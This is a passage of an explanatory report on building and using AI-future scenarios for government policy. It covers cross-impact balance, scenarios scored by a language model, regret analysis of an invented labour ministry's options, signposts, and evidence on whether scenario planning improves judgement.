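No scenario scores above 3 on cooperation, and the only one that scores 3 has the least capable AI. Incoherence probably doesn't fully explain this, since the workshop experts thought that wide use of AI was compatible with both safe AI and high global cooperation. GO-Science left out largely benign futures because most of its experts thought that reaching one would require government action, which the scenarios exclude, but it says that a better future is not implausible. A reader who knows only that the team removed incoherent combinations could easily assume that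 the missing futures are impossible. The 2026 set, which uses the same method with a sixth factor, includes a scenario with the top score for cooperation.

The wording of the states can also exclude futures before anyone strikes out a pair. The outcome "higher use" includes positive public feeling about AI, and "lower use" includes negative feeling, so a world in which nearly everyone uses AI at work and resents it fits neither. Having each state describe only one thing reduces this risk.

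### Unlikely is not contradictory

CFG's nine yes-or-no factors produced 512 combinations. CFG removed those containing pairs or triplets of states that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Inconsistency, implausibility and irrelevance are very different reasons for deleting a future, and CFG's examples show why a group should distinguish between them.

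CFG removed one combination that its own definitions allow. It decided that, without an international agreement, no developer could be a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Those conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese developer that led the world by a year would satisfy both.

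CFG also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot yet greatly speed up AI research, because it thought AI would not become a national security priority without that speed-up. This judgement about how governments behave is open to doubt, because governments can race towards a capability long before it exists, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, which began three years before anyone had a bomb.

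In a third case, CFG left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That makes sense if the aim is to warn governments, but a ministry deciding whether to restrict open models also needs to consider that future, because that is where a restriction would do the most harm for the least benefit.

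Low probability is a poor reason to delete a combination, because every detailed future is unlikely, including the one that will happen. If all 32 combinations were equally likely, each would have a 3 percent chance. With 15,625 equally likely combinations, each would have a 0.006 percent chance.

A stricter rule is to remove a pair only if the definitions conflict or nobody in the group can write two believable sentences about how both states came about. In the university's "Guarded" society, for example, a chip shortage could explain a late arrival date, so that pair can stay. The group should record why it removed each pair, so that a later user can restore a future that was removed only because it seemed unlikely or unhelpful.

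### Cross-impact balance

Many states can coexist but still pull against each other, and several weak influences can add up to a strong one. A list of forbidden pairs cannot capture this. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets. The algorithm, as described by Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, works like this:

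1. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor pushes every other factor towards or away from each of its states, usually from −3 to +3.
2. For a given combination, the analyst adds up the pushes that each possible state receives from the other factors.
3. The combination survives if no factor has another state with a higher total than its present one. Ties are allowed.
4. The analyst, or a computer, repeats this for every combination.

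In symbols, a combination z survives if, for every factor j and every state l that the factor could have,

Σᵢ C(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ, l)

where C(zᵢ, l) is the push that the present state of factor i gives towards state l.

Suppose a group considers three factors: AI capability grows slowly or fast, rivalry between countries is low or high, and adoption is limited or wide. The scores below are invented. Each score measures the push towards a factor's first state, and the second state gets the opposite score, so +2 for limited adoption means −2 for wide adoption.

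| Present state | Towards slow capability | Towards low rivalry | Towards limited adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | | +1 | +2 |
| Fast capability | | −2 | −1 |
| Low rivalry | +1 | | +1 |
| High rivalry | −2 | | −1 |
| Limited adoption | +1 | 0 | |
| Wide adoption | −1 | 0 | |

The combination of fast capability, low rivalry and wide adoption fails because rivalry receives −2 from fast capability, which favours high rivalry. The other two factors are consistent. Capability receives +1 from low rivalry and −1 from wide adoption, while adoption receives −1 from fast capability and +1 from low rivalry. Both totals are zero, so capability can stay fast and adoption can stay wide. The next table gives the totals for all eight combinations. A positive total favours the first state of the factor and a negative total favours the second.

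| Combination | Capability | Rivalry | Adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, low, limited | +2 | +1 | +3 | Survives |
| Slow, low, wide | 0 | +1 | +3 | Fails on adoption |
| Slow, high, limited | −1 | +1 | +1 | Fails on capability and rivalry |
| Slow, high, wide | −3 | +1 | +1 | Fails on all three |
| Fast, low, limited | +2 | −2 | 0 | Fails on capability and rivalry |
| Fast, low, wide | 0 | −2 | 0 | Fails on rivalry |
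| Fast, high, limited | −1 | −2 | −2 | Fails on adoption |
| Fast, high, wide | −3 | −2 | −2 | Survives |

The same arithmetic works for larger systems, where intuition is less reliable. Ten factors can influence each other in 90 ways, and Weimer-Jehle (2023) estimates in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* that about half of these usually matter. He cites psychological research suggesting that people can reliably keep track of at most about seven interacting items at once. In a small example from his earlier paper, five people influence each other's opinions, and only 2 of the 243 possible combinations remain after the contradictory ones are removed. In both, two of the people share an opinion although neither directly influences the other.

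A combination that fails this test is possible but under pressure to change. Weimer-Jehle describes ways to trace that change step by step, adjusting the factors that don't fit until they all do. In the example, a world with slow capability, high rivalry and limited adoption has two factors that don't fit. If rivalry eases first, the world settles at slow capability, low rivalry and limited adoption. If capability speeds up first, adoption follows, and the world settles at fast capability, high rivalry and wide adoption. The steps are mainly a way to find combinations that pass the test, not a forecast, but they show that the order of events can determine which of two very different futures results.

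A society can also stay out of balance for a long time. Both combinations of fast capability and limited adoption fail in the example, yet American factories had electric motors for decades before most factories made much use of them. In Ross and Ross's study of Germany's energy transition, even the starting year, 2025, is out of balance. When the end year is only four or ten years away, a group that keeps only balanced combinations could remove the one that actually occurs.

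### When one score removes the cooperative future

Suppose someone in the group thinks fast AI progress would frighten governments into cooperating, as dangerous incidents do in one of the 2026 British scenarios. The group changes the score for fast capability's effect on low rivalry from −2 to +1 and leaves every other score the same. The combination "fast, low and wide" then survives, and "fast, high and wide" fails. With a score of 0, both survive.

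So the sign of one guess decides whether the group sees fast AI with rivalry or fast AI with cooperation. A foreign ministry that used the first set of scores would have no scenario that justified having inspectors ready for an AI treaty, and one that used the second would not prepare for an arms race. Both could truthfully call their scenarios consistent. In the contents of his 2023 book, Weimer-Jehle lists as one of the method's limits that it studies mental models of reality, not reality itself.

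Averaging the experts' scores doesn't solve this. If half of them choose −2 and half choose +1, the average is −0.5 and the cooperative future is removed. It is safer to run the calculation separately for each expert and keep any combination that remains in at least one of the results, even if this leaves more futures to choose from.

How a group divides the scoring among experts can also affect the results. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the influences on one factor by the same positive number does not change the results, but the proof does not cover the influences one factor has on others. If a specialist in geopolitics gives 3s where an engineer would give 1s, and each scores the effects of their own field, geopolitical rivalry may dominate the results because of the specialist's scoring habits. Each expert should therefore score the influences on the factor they know best.

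### Scores from AI-simulated experts

Fifteen factors with three states each need 1,890 scores, nine for each of 210 ordered pairs of factors. Ross and Ross had a Google language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, assign the scores by playing all five experts on a panel covering policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. They told it to argue and to note any dissent before settling on one answer. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

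Ross and Ross wanted timelines, so instead of listing every balanced combination, they ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050. They added random shocks and varied the scores, more widely where the model was less confident. This is a good way to avoid depending on a single number, but an overconfident model can still rule out a future. In the three-factor example, suppose that the −2 varied along a bell curve while the other scores stayed fixed. With the standard deviation that Ross and Ross use for the lowest confidence (1.5), the score would rise above zero, and the cooperative future would survive, in about 9 percent of runs. With the standard deviation for the highest confidence (0.2), that would practically never happen.

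The study shows that a language model can complete the whole procedure, which Ross and Ross say takes days instead of months. They did not compare its scores with human experts' scores, or test whether the same procedure would have captured the course of a past energy transition. They kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that people can audit each decision, and call this a "Glass Box" validation standard. The transcripts record how the model argued for each score, but they can't establish that the score is right. One model also played all five experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people with different training. Ross and Ross also warn that balanced scores do not guarantee a coherent story.

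The model also screened out timelines with patterns such as backsliding after improvement. This rule is risky, since Germany's real nuclear policy reversed in 2010 and again in 2011. A second simulated panel, made up of ten stakeholders, then compared four timelines and chose one, with instructions to prefer those that reached net-zero emissions by 2050. An energy modeller who needs one set of inputs can use the chosen timeline, but a government that wants to test a policy against bad luck needs the rejected ones.

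A more cautious use would be to have a model draft all 1,890 scores, then ask human experts about the few that affect which combinations are removed.

### Choosing a small and varied set

Most users want three to six clearly different scenarios, according to Weimer-Jehle. Voting on scenarios individually is a poor way to choose them, because five popular scenarios may all be popular for the same reason. Whether a scenario adds variety depends on which others the group has already chosen.

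The "max-min" method, one of those in Weimer-Jehle's book, picks scenarios that differ widely from each other. In a simple version, the group starts with the two scenarios furthest apart, then repeatedly adds the one whose nearest neighbour among those already chosen is furthest away. The five scenarios from 2023 can serve as an example, with distance measured by adding up the differences between their scores.

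"Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI Disappoints" are furthest apart, at 13 points out of a possible 20, so they go into the set first. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" comes third because it is 8 points from the nearer of those two, compared with 7 for "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and 5 for "AI 'Wild West'". Each of the remaining two is then only 5 points from a scenario already in the set.

Suppose the team had also kept a cooperative future with capable, safe and widely used AI, scoring 4, 3, 5, 4 and 5 on the same axes. It would be 10 points from the nearer of the first two scenarios, so it would come third, ahead of "Knife's Edge". By this measure, leaving it out made the 2023 set a good deal less varied. A point counts the same on every axis, so a group that cares most about one factor should give that factor more weight.

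The calculation can only select from combinations still on the list, so before settling on a set of scenarios, the group should check that every state of every factor appears in at least one of them. If a state is missing, the group should either add a scenario that includes it or write down why it is missing.

If too few combinations survive, the group can consider those that fail by a small margin. For each factor, Weimer-Jehle compares the total for its state in the combination with the total for its best alternative, and uses the largest shortfall to measure how badly the combination fails. With the original scores in the three-factor example, the combination of slow capability, high rivalry and limited adoption fails by 2 points, while the other five failing combinations do so by 4 or 6. A group that found its two surviving combinations too extreme could add this one as a third scenario,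 in which governments compete over AI that improves slowly and that few people use.

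## Testing a decision against the scenarios

Once a group has chosen its scenarios, it can work out how each option would turn out in each one. The Government Office for Science calls this stress testing. For each scenario, officials ask whether a plan still works and where it fails. Putting rough numbers on the answers takes longer, but it shows how much the choice matters and which disagreements are worth settling. The example used throughout this section, including its figures, is invented.

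### A labour ministry with three options

In 2027, a labour ministry expects AI to take over some office work but doesn't know how much or when. It is considering three options:

- **Retrain:** put office workers through courses now, at a cost of €9 billion.
- **Insure:** pass a law now that makes unemployment benefit higher and longer-lasting as soon as unemployment rises one percentage point above the previous year's average. Setting up the system and keeping it ready costs €4 billion.
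- **Wait:** spend nothing and legislate if the job losses come.

In the three capability trajectories, AI levels off when it can do a fifth, half or nine tenths of the country's office work, unsupervised and for less than the workers' wages. The arrival date, 2028 or 2035, is the year it reaches that level. In one context, public institutions are strong, so colleges fill their courses and benefit offices pay within a month. In the other, institutions are weak, so colleges can't find teachers and benefit claims take half a year.

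That makes twelve combinations, of which the ministry keeps five.

| AI can do | Strong, 2028 | Weak, 2028 | Strong, 2035 | Weak, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of office work | – | – | Kept | – |
| Half | Kept | Kept | Kept | – |
| Nine tenths | – | Kept | – | – |

None of the twelve scenarios contradicts itself. The ministry dropped seven to save work, but made sure every capability level, context and date appears in at least one of the remaining five. It also kept pairs that differ in only one respect, so it can see the effect of each difference.

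### Costs and regret

The ministry counts the wages workers lose up to 2040, plus the cost of the programme. It leaves out the benefit payments themselves, because they move money from taxpayers to workers.

In the "half, strong, 2028" scenario, workers lose €40 billion if the ministry waits. Retraining cuts that loss to €11 billion, or €20 billion including the cost of the courses. Insurance cuts it to €22 billion, or €26 billion including the cost of the insurance, because people can afford to look for a suitable job instead of taking the first one. If AI arrives in 2035, the skills taught in 2027 are out of date, so retraining adds €9 billion to the cost of waiting. A strong state also has time to pass the insurance law later, so passing it in 2027 adds €4 billion with no benefit.

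Regret is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. The table gives each cost in billions of euros, with the regret in brackets.

| Scenario | Retrain | Insure | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, strong, 2028 | 20 (0) | 26 (6) | 40 (20) |
| Half, weak, 2028 | 38 (0) | 40 (2) | 52 (14) |
| Nine tenths, weak, 2028 | 95 (15) | 80 (0) | 100 (20) |
| Half, strong, 2035 | 24 (9) | 19 (4) | 15 (0) |
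| A fifth, strong, 2035 | 12 (9) | 7 (4) | 3 (0) |
| Worst regret | 15 | 6 | 20 |

Insurance has the smallest worst regret, although it is the best option in only one of the five scenarios. A ministry that picked the option with the lowest worst *cost* would also choose insurance, but it would be comparing the options only in the nine-tenths scenario, where all of them are expensive. Regret takes account of what the ministry could have saved in the milder scenarios.

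Under this rule, a single far-fetched scenario can decide the result, though it doesn't here. Without the nine-tenths scenario, the worst regret for retraining falls to 9, still more than 6. The rule also doesn't account for who bears the cost. A billion euros lost by cleaners who used to work in the emptied offices counts the same as a billion lost by lawyers.

### Changing one thing at a time

The ministry starts from the scenario "half, strong, 2028" and first changes only the arrival date. Retraining is the best option for 2028, and waiting is best for 2035. The ministry then returns to the starting scenario and changes only the context, from strong institutions to weak ones. Every option now costs more. Retraining is still best, but its lead over insurance shrinks from €6 billion to €2 billion.

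So far the decision seems to depend on the date and not the context, though the ministry has tested the context only with an early arrival. To check, it brings back a scenario it had dropped, "half, weak, 2035", and estimates that retraining would cost €36 billion, insurance €24 billion and waiting €27 billion. Insurance costs least because a weak state would not manage to set the system up later, even with several years' notice.

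| Best option when AI can do half of office work | 2028 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions | Retrain, by 6 | Wait, by 4 |
| Weak institutions | Retrain, by 2 | Insure, by 3 |

The arrival date changes the best option in both contexts, while the context changes it only if AI arrives late. If the ministry can study only one of the two more closely, it should study the date. Capability can change the best option too. With weak institutions and arrival in 2028, raising it from half to nine tenths shifts the best option from retraining to insurance, because at that level AI can also do many of the jobs that the courses lead to.

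These results depend on the ministry's inputs, especially the assumption that courses taken in 2027 are useless by 2035. That assumption could be very wrong without changing the answer for strong institutions, because retraining would have to save more than €9 billion of the €15 billion in late losses to be better than waiting.

### Two sets of probabilities

Suppose the ministry has two advisers, one who puts an 80 percent chance on the 2028 scenarios and another who puts 15 percent on them. The probability each adviser gives a kept scenario must include the probability of similar scenarios that were dropped, so that the total is 100 percent. Each adviser also has to judge how likely weak institutions are given the arrival date, as in the arrival formula.

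| Scenario | Early adviser | Late adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Half, strong, 2028 | 50% | 5% |
| Half, weak, 2028 | 25% | 5% |
| Nine tenths, weak, 2028 | 5% | 5% |
| Half, strong, 2035 | 15% | 45% |
| A fifth, strong, 2035 | 5% | 40% |
| **Average regret: retrain** | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| **Average regret: insure** | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| **Average regret: wait** | 14.5 | 2.7 |

Average regret weights each scenario's regret by its probability and ranks the options in the same order as average cost. The early adviser would retrain and the late adviser would wait. Neither would choose insurance, the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

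A minister who can't decide which adviser to believe can work out how much weight on the early adviser would change her choice. Waiting has the lowest average regret if she gives the early adviser less than about 10 percent of the weight, retraining does if she gives more than about 72 percent, and insurance does anywhere in between. She only needs to judge which of these ranges applies, not settle on an exact probability.

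### The dispute over publishing probabilities

The Government Office for Science places the likelihood of its scenarios "outside the scope" of its work, mainly because it sees AI's future as a case of deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes and more data or calculation can't turn this into a known risk. Its scenarios also aren't mutually exclusive, so giving them probabilities that add up to 100 percent would make little sense. The Office expects the real future to mix elements from several scenarios or to move from one to another.

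The appliedAI Institute designed its three projections so that exactly one will come closest to what happens by 2029. It assigns a 5 percent probability to a plateau in AI capabilities, 50 percent to continued progress at the recent pace, and 45 percent to accelerating progress. It considers a plateau unlikely because all the technical drivers it tracks are advancing and the largest American cloud companies are investing over $600 billion in 2026. The continued-progress projection extrapolates the current trend. For acceleration, the institute cites the timelines of AI company leaders and early signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

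The institute tells policymakers to use the probabilities to judge urgency, and it sorts 33 proposed measures accordingly. It labels twenty "no regret" because they are worth doing under any projection. Another eight are for continued or accelerated progress, which together have a 95 percent probability, and five, including emergency retraining for displaced workers, are for acceleration alone. The institute's "no regret" is a weaker claim than zero regret in the ministry's table, because a training platform could be worth having in every future and still be a worse use of the money than something else.

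The institute also promises to review its figures every quarter, and within two weeks of certain events, such as AI scoring above 90 percent on three tests of practical work at once. If a probability moves by more than five percentage points, it publishes an explanation. These rules make the figures easier to trust, because readers can hold the institute to them. But another event on the list is that several AI companies report that AI writes most of their research code, and the institute's site already cites a report that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Unless "research code" means something much narrower, that event had already happened.

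Decisions based on scenarios involve probabilities even when none are published. The health department used only the three British scenarios with more capable AI, which in practice gave slow progress zero weight. The Government Office for Science itself expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at the front, is less likely than the others, at least in that respect. Readers who get no numbers will also supply their own, and people tend to overestimate how likely detailed stories are.

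But a published number can seem more authoritative than its evidence warrants. The institute's reasons support 35 or 60 percent just as well as 45, and METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would probably raise the figure. The projections also differ only in the speed of AI progress, so a ministry can't use them to estimate how likely weak public institutions are.

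The ministry's example suggests a reasonable compromise for scenarios that many departments will use for different purposes. The scenarios can be published without probabilities, while each department records the probabilities at which its own choice would change and what each participant believes. The institute's approach works better where someone has to rank dozens of measures and can't analyse each one.

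### Searching for the ways a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, leaves probabilities until the end. It starts from a plan:

1. The analysts state the plan and what would count as failure.
2. They use a computer model to calculate the result under thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for what the failures have in common, for example an early arrival together with slow benefit payments.
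4. They change the plan to protect it against those conditions, run the model again, and show what the extra protection costs.
5. The decision-makers judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

The argument for this order is that people who disagree about the future can still agree about what would make a plan fail. The two advisers could argue for months about the chance of arrival in 2028, but they could agree much sooner that insurance is no use if nobody receives the money in time.

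The ministry can do a small version by hand. If each month's delay in paying the higher benefit adds €1 billion to the cost of insurance in all three 2028 scenarios, a four-month delay still leaves insurance with a smaller worst regret than retraining, €10 billion against €11 billion. A five-month delay reverses the order, with €11 billion for insurance and €10 billion for retraining. Insurance therefore has the smaller worst regret only if the payments are less than four and a half months late, and the ministry can test whether they would be before it passes the law. The Government Office for Science recommends a similar exercise, in which officials suppose that a policy they expect to work has failed.

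The method needs a model that connects policies to outcomes, and no model of AI and jobs has much of a track record. If every run assumes that displaced workers keep looking for jobs, thousands of runs won't show what happens when they give up. The analysts also choose what counts as failure. A finance ministry might choose spending above a set limit, while a labour ministry might choose lost wages above a set limit, and they would find different weaknesses in the same plan.

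### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event or number that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. It is only useful for a decision if someone has fixed in advance the level that matters and what they will do when it is reached. The ministry, having chosen insurance, might set these three:

| Signpost | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: share of office work that AI can do, in a test the ministry repeats every six months | 35 percent before the end of 2027 | Open retraining places at once, before layoffs begin |
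| Capability: share of the work AI can do in the jobs that the courses lead to | Half | Stop adding places for those jobs and move the money to income support |
| Context: share of benefit claims that offices pay within a month | Below 80 percent for two quarters in a row | Hire claims staff and switch to a flat payment that needs no individual assessment |

The timing signpost separates 2028 from 2035, the difference the ministry found to matter most. The capability signpost identifies the future in which retraining fails. The context signpost doesn't involve AI, and it could give a warning years before AI arrives.

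Each threshold has to leave enough time to act. If a course takes nine months to organise, a signpost that changes only when people lose their jobs gives warning nine months too late. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms, and for the ministry a false alarm means spending €9 billion on courses that nobody needs yet.

The insurance law has the same problem, because its trigger is in effect a signpost that starts the action automatically. To avoid reacting to a random jump, the ministry might require two quarterly unemployment figures in a row above the threshold, which adds three months. If the statistics office takes another six weeks to publish, the delay reaches four and a half months, and insurance loses its whole advantage over retraining even before any claims are processed. Weekly counts of new benefit claims would be faster but noisier.

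Unemployment benefit can also miss the people AI affects first. In two of the British scenarios, recruitment to entry-level jobs collapses in many sectors. Someone who never gets a first job may have no unemployment insurance to claim, so a ministry that worries about this should also track entry-level vacancies.

Published scenario sets rarely specify what to do when AI crosses a threshold. The Government Office for Science tells users to ask what they would need to measure, but leaves them to set the thresholds. The appliedAI Institute gives thresholds, but crossing one leads to a new probability estimate, and a ministry would still have to decide how to respond.

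### What UK departments are known to have done

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It doesn't name the policies or say whether any changed.

It describes only one case, the health department's. Officials adapted the uncertainties to their own field. Adoption, for example, came to include whether the health service would build its own expertise or become locked into one supplier. They compared the effects on patients, staff, social care and equity in each of their three scenarios. Then they interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used the transcripts to refine the scenarios. The work is thorough and other departments could copy it, but the account covers only the method, so an outsider can't tell which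 health plans held up.

The public record is thinner on jobs. Thirteen departments and other government bodies contributed to the workshops for the 2026 scenarios, but the list does not include the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs unemployment benefits. According to PoliticsHome, the employment minister Diana Johnson wrote that the department had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment, although the government was planning for a range of outcomes. PoliticsHome suspects that officials were doing more modelling than they wanted voters to know about, but its only evidence is her convoluted wording.

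In a House of Lords exchange in February 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister said that the government was "planning for all possible outcomes". A peer worried that it did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them. The minister answered with a plan to train 10 million workers and promised evidence from a new AI and the Future of Work Unit. He did not mention "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a scenario that the government had published ten months earlier, but that may only mean that his briefing left it out.

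The government seems to have adopted the idea of signposts. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that officials were watching data to see which of several plausible outcomes was approaching. The Future of Work Unit is supposed to advise on when to introduce new policies (Markson, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, 2026). Its job is hard because the evidence doesn't yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions, as the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledges.

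By September, Britain was preparing for possible "unprecedented" job losses from AI, according to *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* (Koopman, 2026). In a written answer of 16 November, *Employment* (UK Parliament, 2026), the Department for Work and Pensions describes free AI training for every adult and £23 million for an AI Economics Institute, whose research should help the government respond to labour market shocks. The department sees little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today and says the government is monitoring for the changes it expects. In the invented ministry's terms, this is closest to retraining now and watching the signposts, but the answer gives no threshold at which the government would do something else.

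## Judging whether the exercise was any good

A bad outcome alone doesn't show that the scenarios behind a decision were poor. If the labour ministry passes its insurance law and AI then stalls for ten years, the ministry will have spent €4 billion for nothing, but its scenarios may still have been good. Researchers have instead tested whether scenarios change people's judgement, and a few published sets of scenarios are now old enough to compare with events.

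### Experiments with students and experts

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in terms of gains rather than losses. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced this bias in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated the quality themselves.

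For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran day-long workshops with experts at a state transport department, a port and a federal agency in the United States, all of which were planning freight infrastructure. In the morning, each expert worked with one scenario in a small group. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared results. At the department and the port, the experts stated privately, before and after, whether their organization should make each investment and how sure they were.

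At the port, 70 percent of the 285 judgements changed in some way over the exercise, but average confidence barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. Phadnis and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. MBA students in a 1993 study became less confident in their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology undergraduates in a 1996 study became more confident than a control group.

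At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of funding 13 kinds of infrastructure, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. The share of answers that favoured the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent, which is encouraging for anyone planning around an unknown arrival date. But the workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day of argument with colleagues might have had the same effect without the scenarios.

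The results from the morning sessions are more worrying. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable in 63 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgements. The questionnaire still asked about the next thirty years in general, and the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the experts moved towards whichever scenario they were given. Some may simply have followed their group, whose vote determined which investments counted as useful. Either way, a department that reads only the scenario closest to its own work risks the same effect.

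Two newer experiments test narrower claims. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a business game in which they had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to it, though the exercise helped less if the old strategy had worked very well for them. Because switching was always right in this game, the result is less helpful to a ministry that doesn't yet know whether its old policy has stopped working.

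*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested how changing one word in a question affects the range of values people give. In the study, 264 graduates recruited online saw diagrams of what drives British house prices and COVID-19 deaths, and gave a high and a low value for a few months to a year ahead. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" or "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For deaths, the difference between "probable" and "plausible" was not statistically significant.

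Scenario workshops commonly ask for outcomes that are extreme but plausible, and the Government Office for Science defined its AI axes that way. If participants take "plausible" to mean "probable", the ends of the axes may be too close together. Asking for surprising values is an easy way to widen the range, but this is an improvement only if the original range was too narrow. More extreme answers don't show that it was, because participants may only be following instructions.

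### Why detailed stories seem too likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a test of professional forecasters in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations within the next year or so. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, so the story is easier to believe even though the added event makes it less probable.

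Scenarios are mostly made up of such reasons. Suppose the ministry writes a five-step story in which each step is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| AI can do half of office work by 2028 | 80% |
| Most large firms buy it | 64% |
| They cut staff instead of producing more | 51% |
| The dismissed workers find no similar jobs | 41% |
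| Unemployment rises by a percentage point | 33% |

The whole story is about 33 percent likely, though a reader who finds every step likely may put it at about 80 percent. The 33 percent covers only this route to higher unemployment, which an ordinary recession could also cause. If there is a 15 percent chance of that when any step fails to happen, the chance of higher unemployment is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.15, or about 43 percent. The ministry should use the 43 percent figure for its insurance law, which pays out whatever the cause.

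Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found a related problem in experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts who worked through detailed scenarios raised the probabilities of so many of them that the total exceeded 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the experts most willing to consider other views, who were usually the better forecasters. Considering more futures can therefore produce probabilities that don't add up, even when it corrects a different error.

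A bias like this could change the ministry's decision. Retraining had the lowest average regret once the minister gave the early adviser more than about 72 percent of the weight. If a vivid story about 2028 raised that weight from 60 to 75 percent, she would switch from insurance to retraining without having learned anything new. She can guard against this by writing down her probabilities before she reads the stories and explaining any later change. Making the probabilities add up to 100 percent also helps, but not with the British scenarios, because they overlap.

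### What the British revision kept

The two British sets of AI scenarios allow a rare comparison because the same office produced both, about two and a half years apart, using the same method and end year. This table gives the scores of four scenarios from 2023 and their closest successors from 2026.

| 2023 and 2026 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
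| AI Disappoints, Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West", Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce, Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

Half of the twenty scores stayed the same. The fifth old scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", became part of Take-Off, and the hopeful Augmented Growth replaced it.

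The biggest change was to the capability scale itself. The 2023 "Wild West" scenario had "moderately capable" systems and scored 3. Its successor scores 1, even though its AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Anyone who compares only the scores would wrongly think that the office had lowered its expectations.

Some of the revisions respond to events. The Government Office for Science dropped the idea that AI might "conclusively disappoint". Investors had not yet become disappointed as the old scenario described, since the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The new scenarios still include a fall in the market, but in 2028. They also give China a larger role, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025 and Chinese developers took the lead in models that anyone can download.

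Other revisions correct mistakes in the first set. The office raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the story about lost jobs because AI can't displace large numbers of workers unless many firms use it, which was just as true in 2023. It also cut the safety score in the "Knife's Edge" story from 4 to 1, partly because the story had always been about AI that might not do what its makers intended. A reviewer who read each story beside its scores could have caught both problems before publication. The new document also has an inconsistency, since Slow Burn scores 2 for access in the list of changes and 3 in the scenario itself.

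All five underlying uncertainties remained, and job losses were added as a sixth. This suggests the first team chose sensibly, but it isn't a demanding test, because capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation would also have been reasonable headings for nuclear power in 1955.

GO-Science wrote the first set of scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and warned that parts might soon be out of date. The 2026 document explains how the scenarios changed but does not grade the old ones against events, which would be difficult because both sets mainly describe 2030. The AI Futures Project could grade *AI 2027* after one year because the story contained measurable claims about specific dates. If each British scenario included two or three such claims for 2027 and 2028, departments would have an early idea of which parts to stop using.

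### A widely used framework and one matching story

The climate framework has a longer record. O'Neill, Carter and colleagues reviewed it in *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (2020) and counted more than 1,370 analyses that had used the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. According to IIASA (2020), about half of the studies examined the effects of climate change and a third examined how to avoid it. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the framework largely meets researchers' immediate needs, though with "some mixed successes". Carter told Syke, the Finnish Environment Institute, that a major challenge was interpreting the global pathways for particular countries, regions and sectors. The university would face the same difficulty if it borrowed the pathways.

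The wide use of the pathways shows that they gave researchers a common starting point, which was one of their purposes. It doesn't show that they describe the future well, because hundreds of teams can share the same mistaken assumption.

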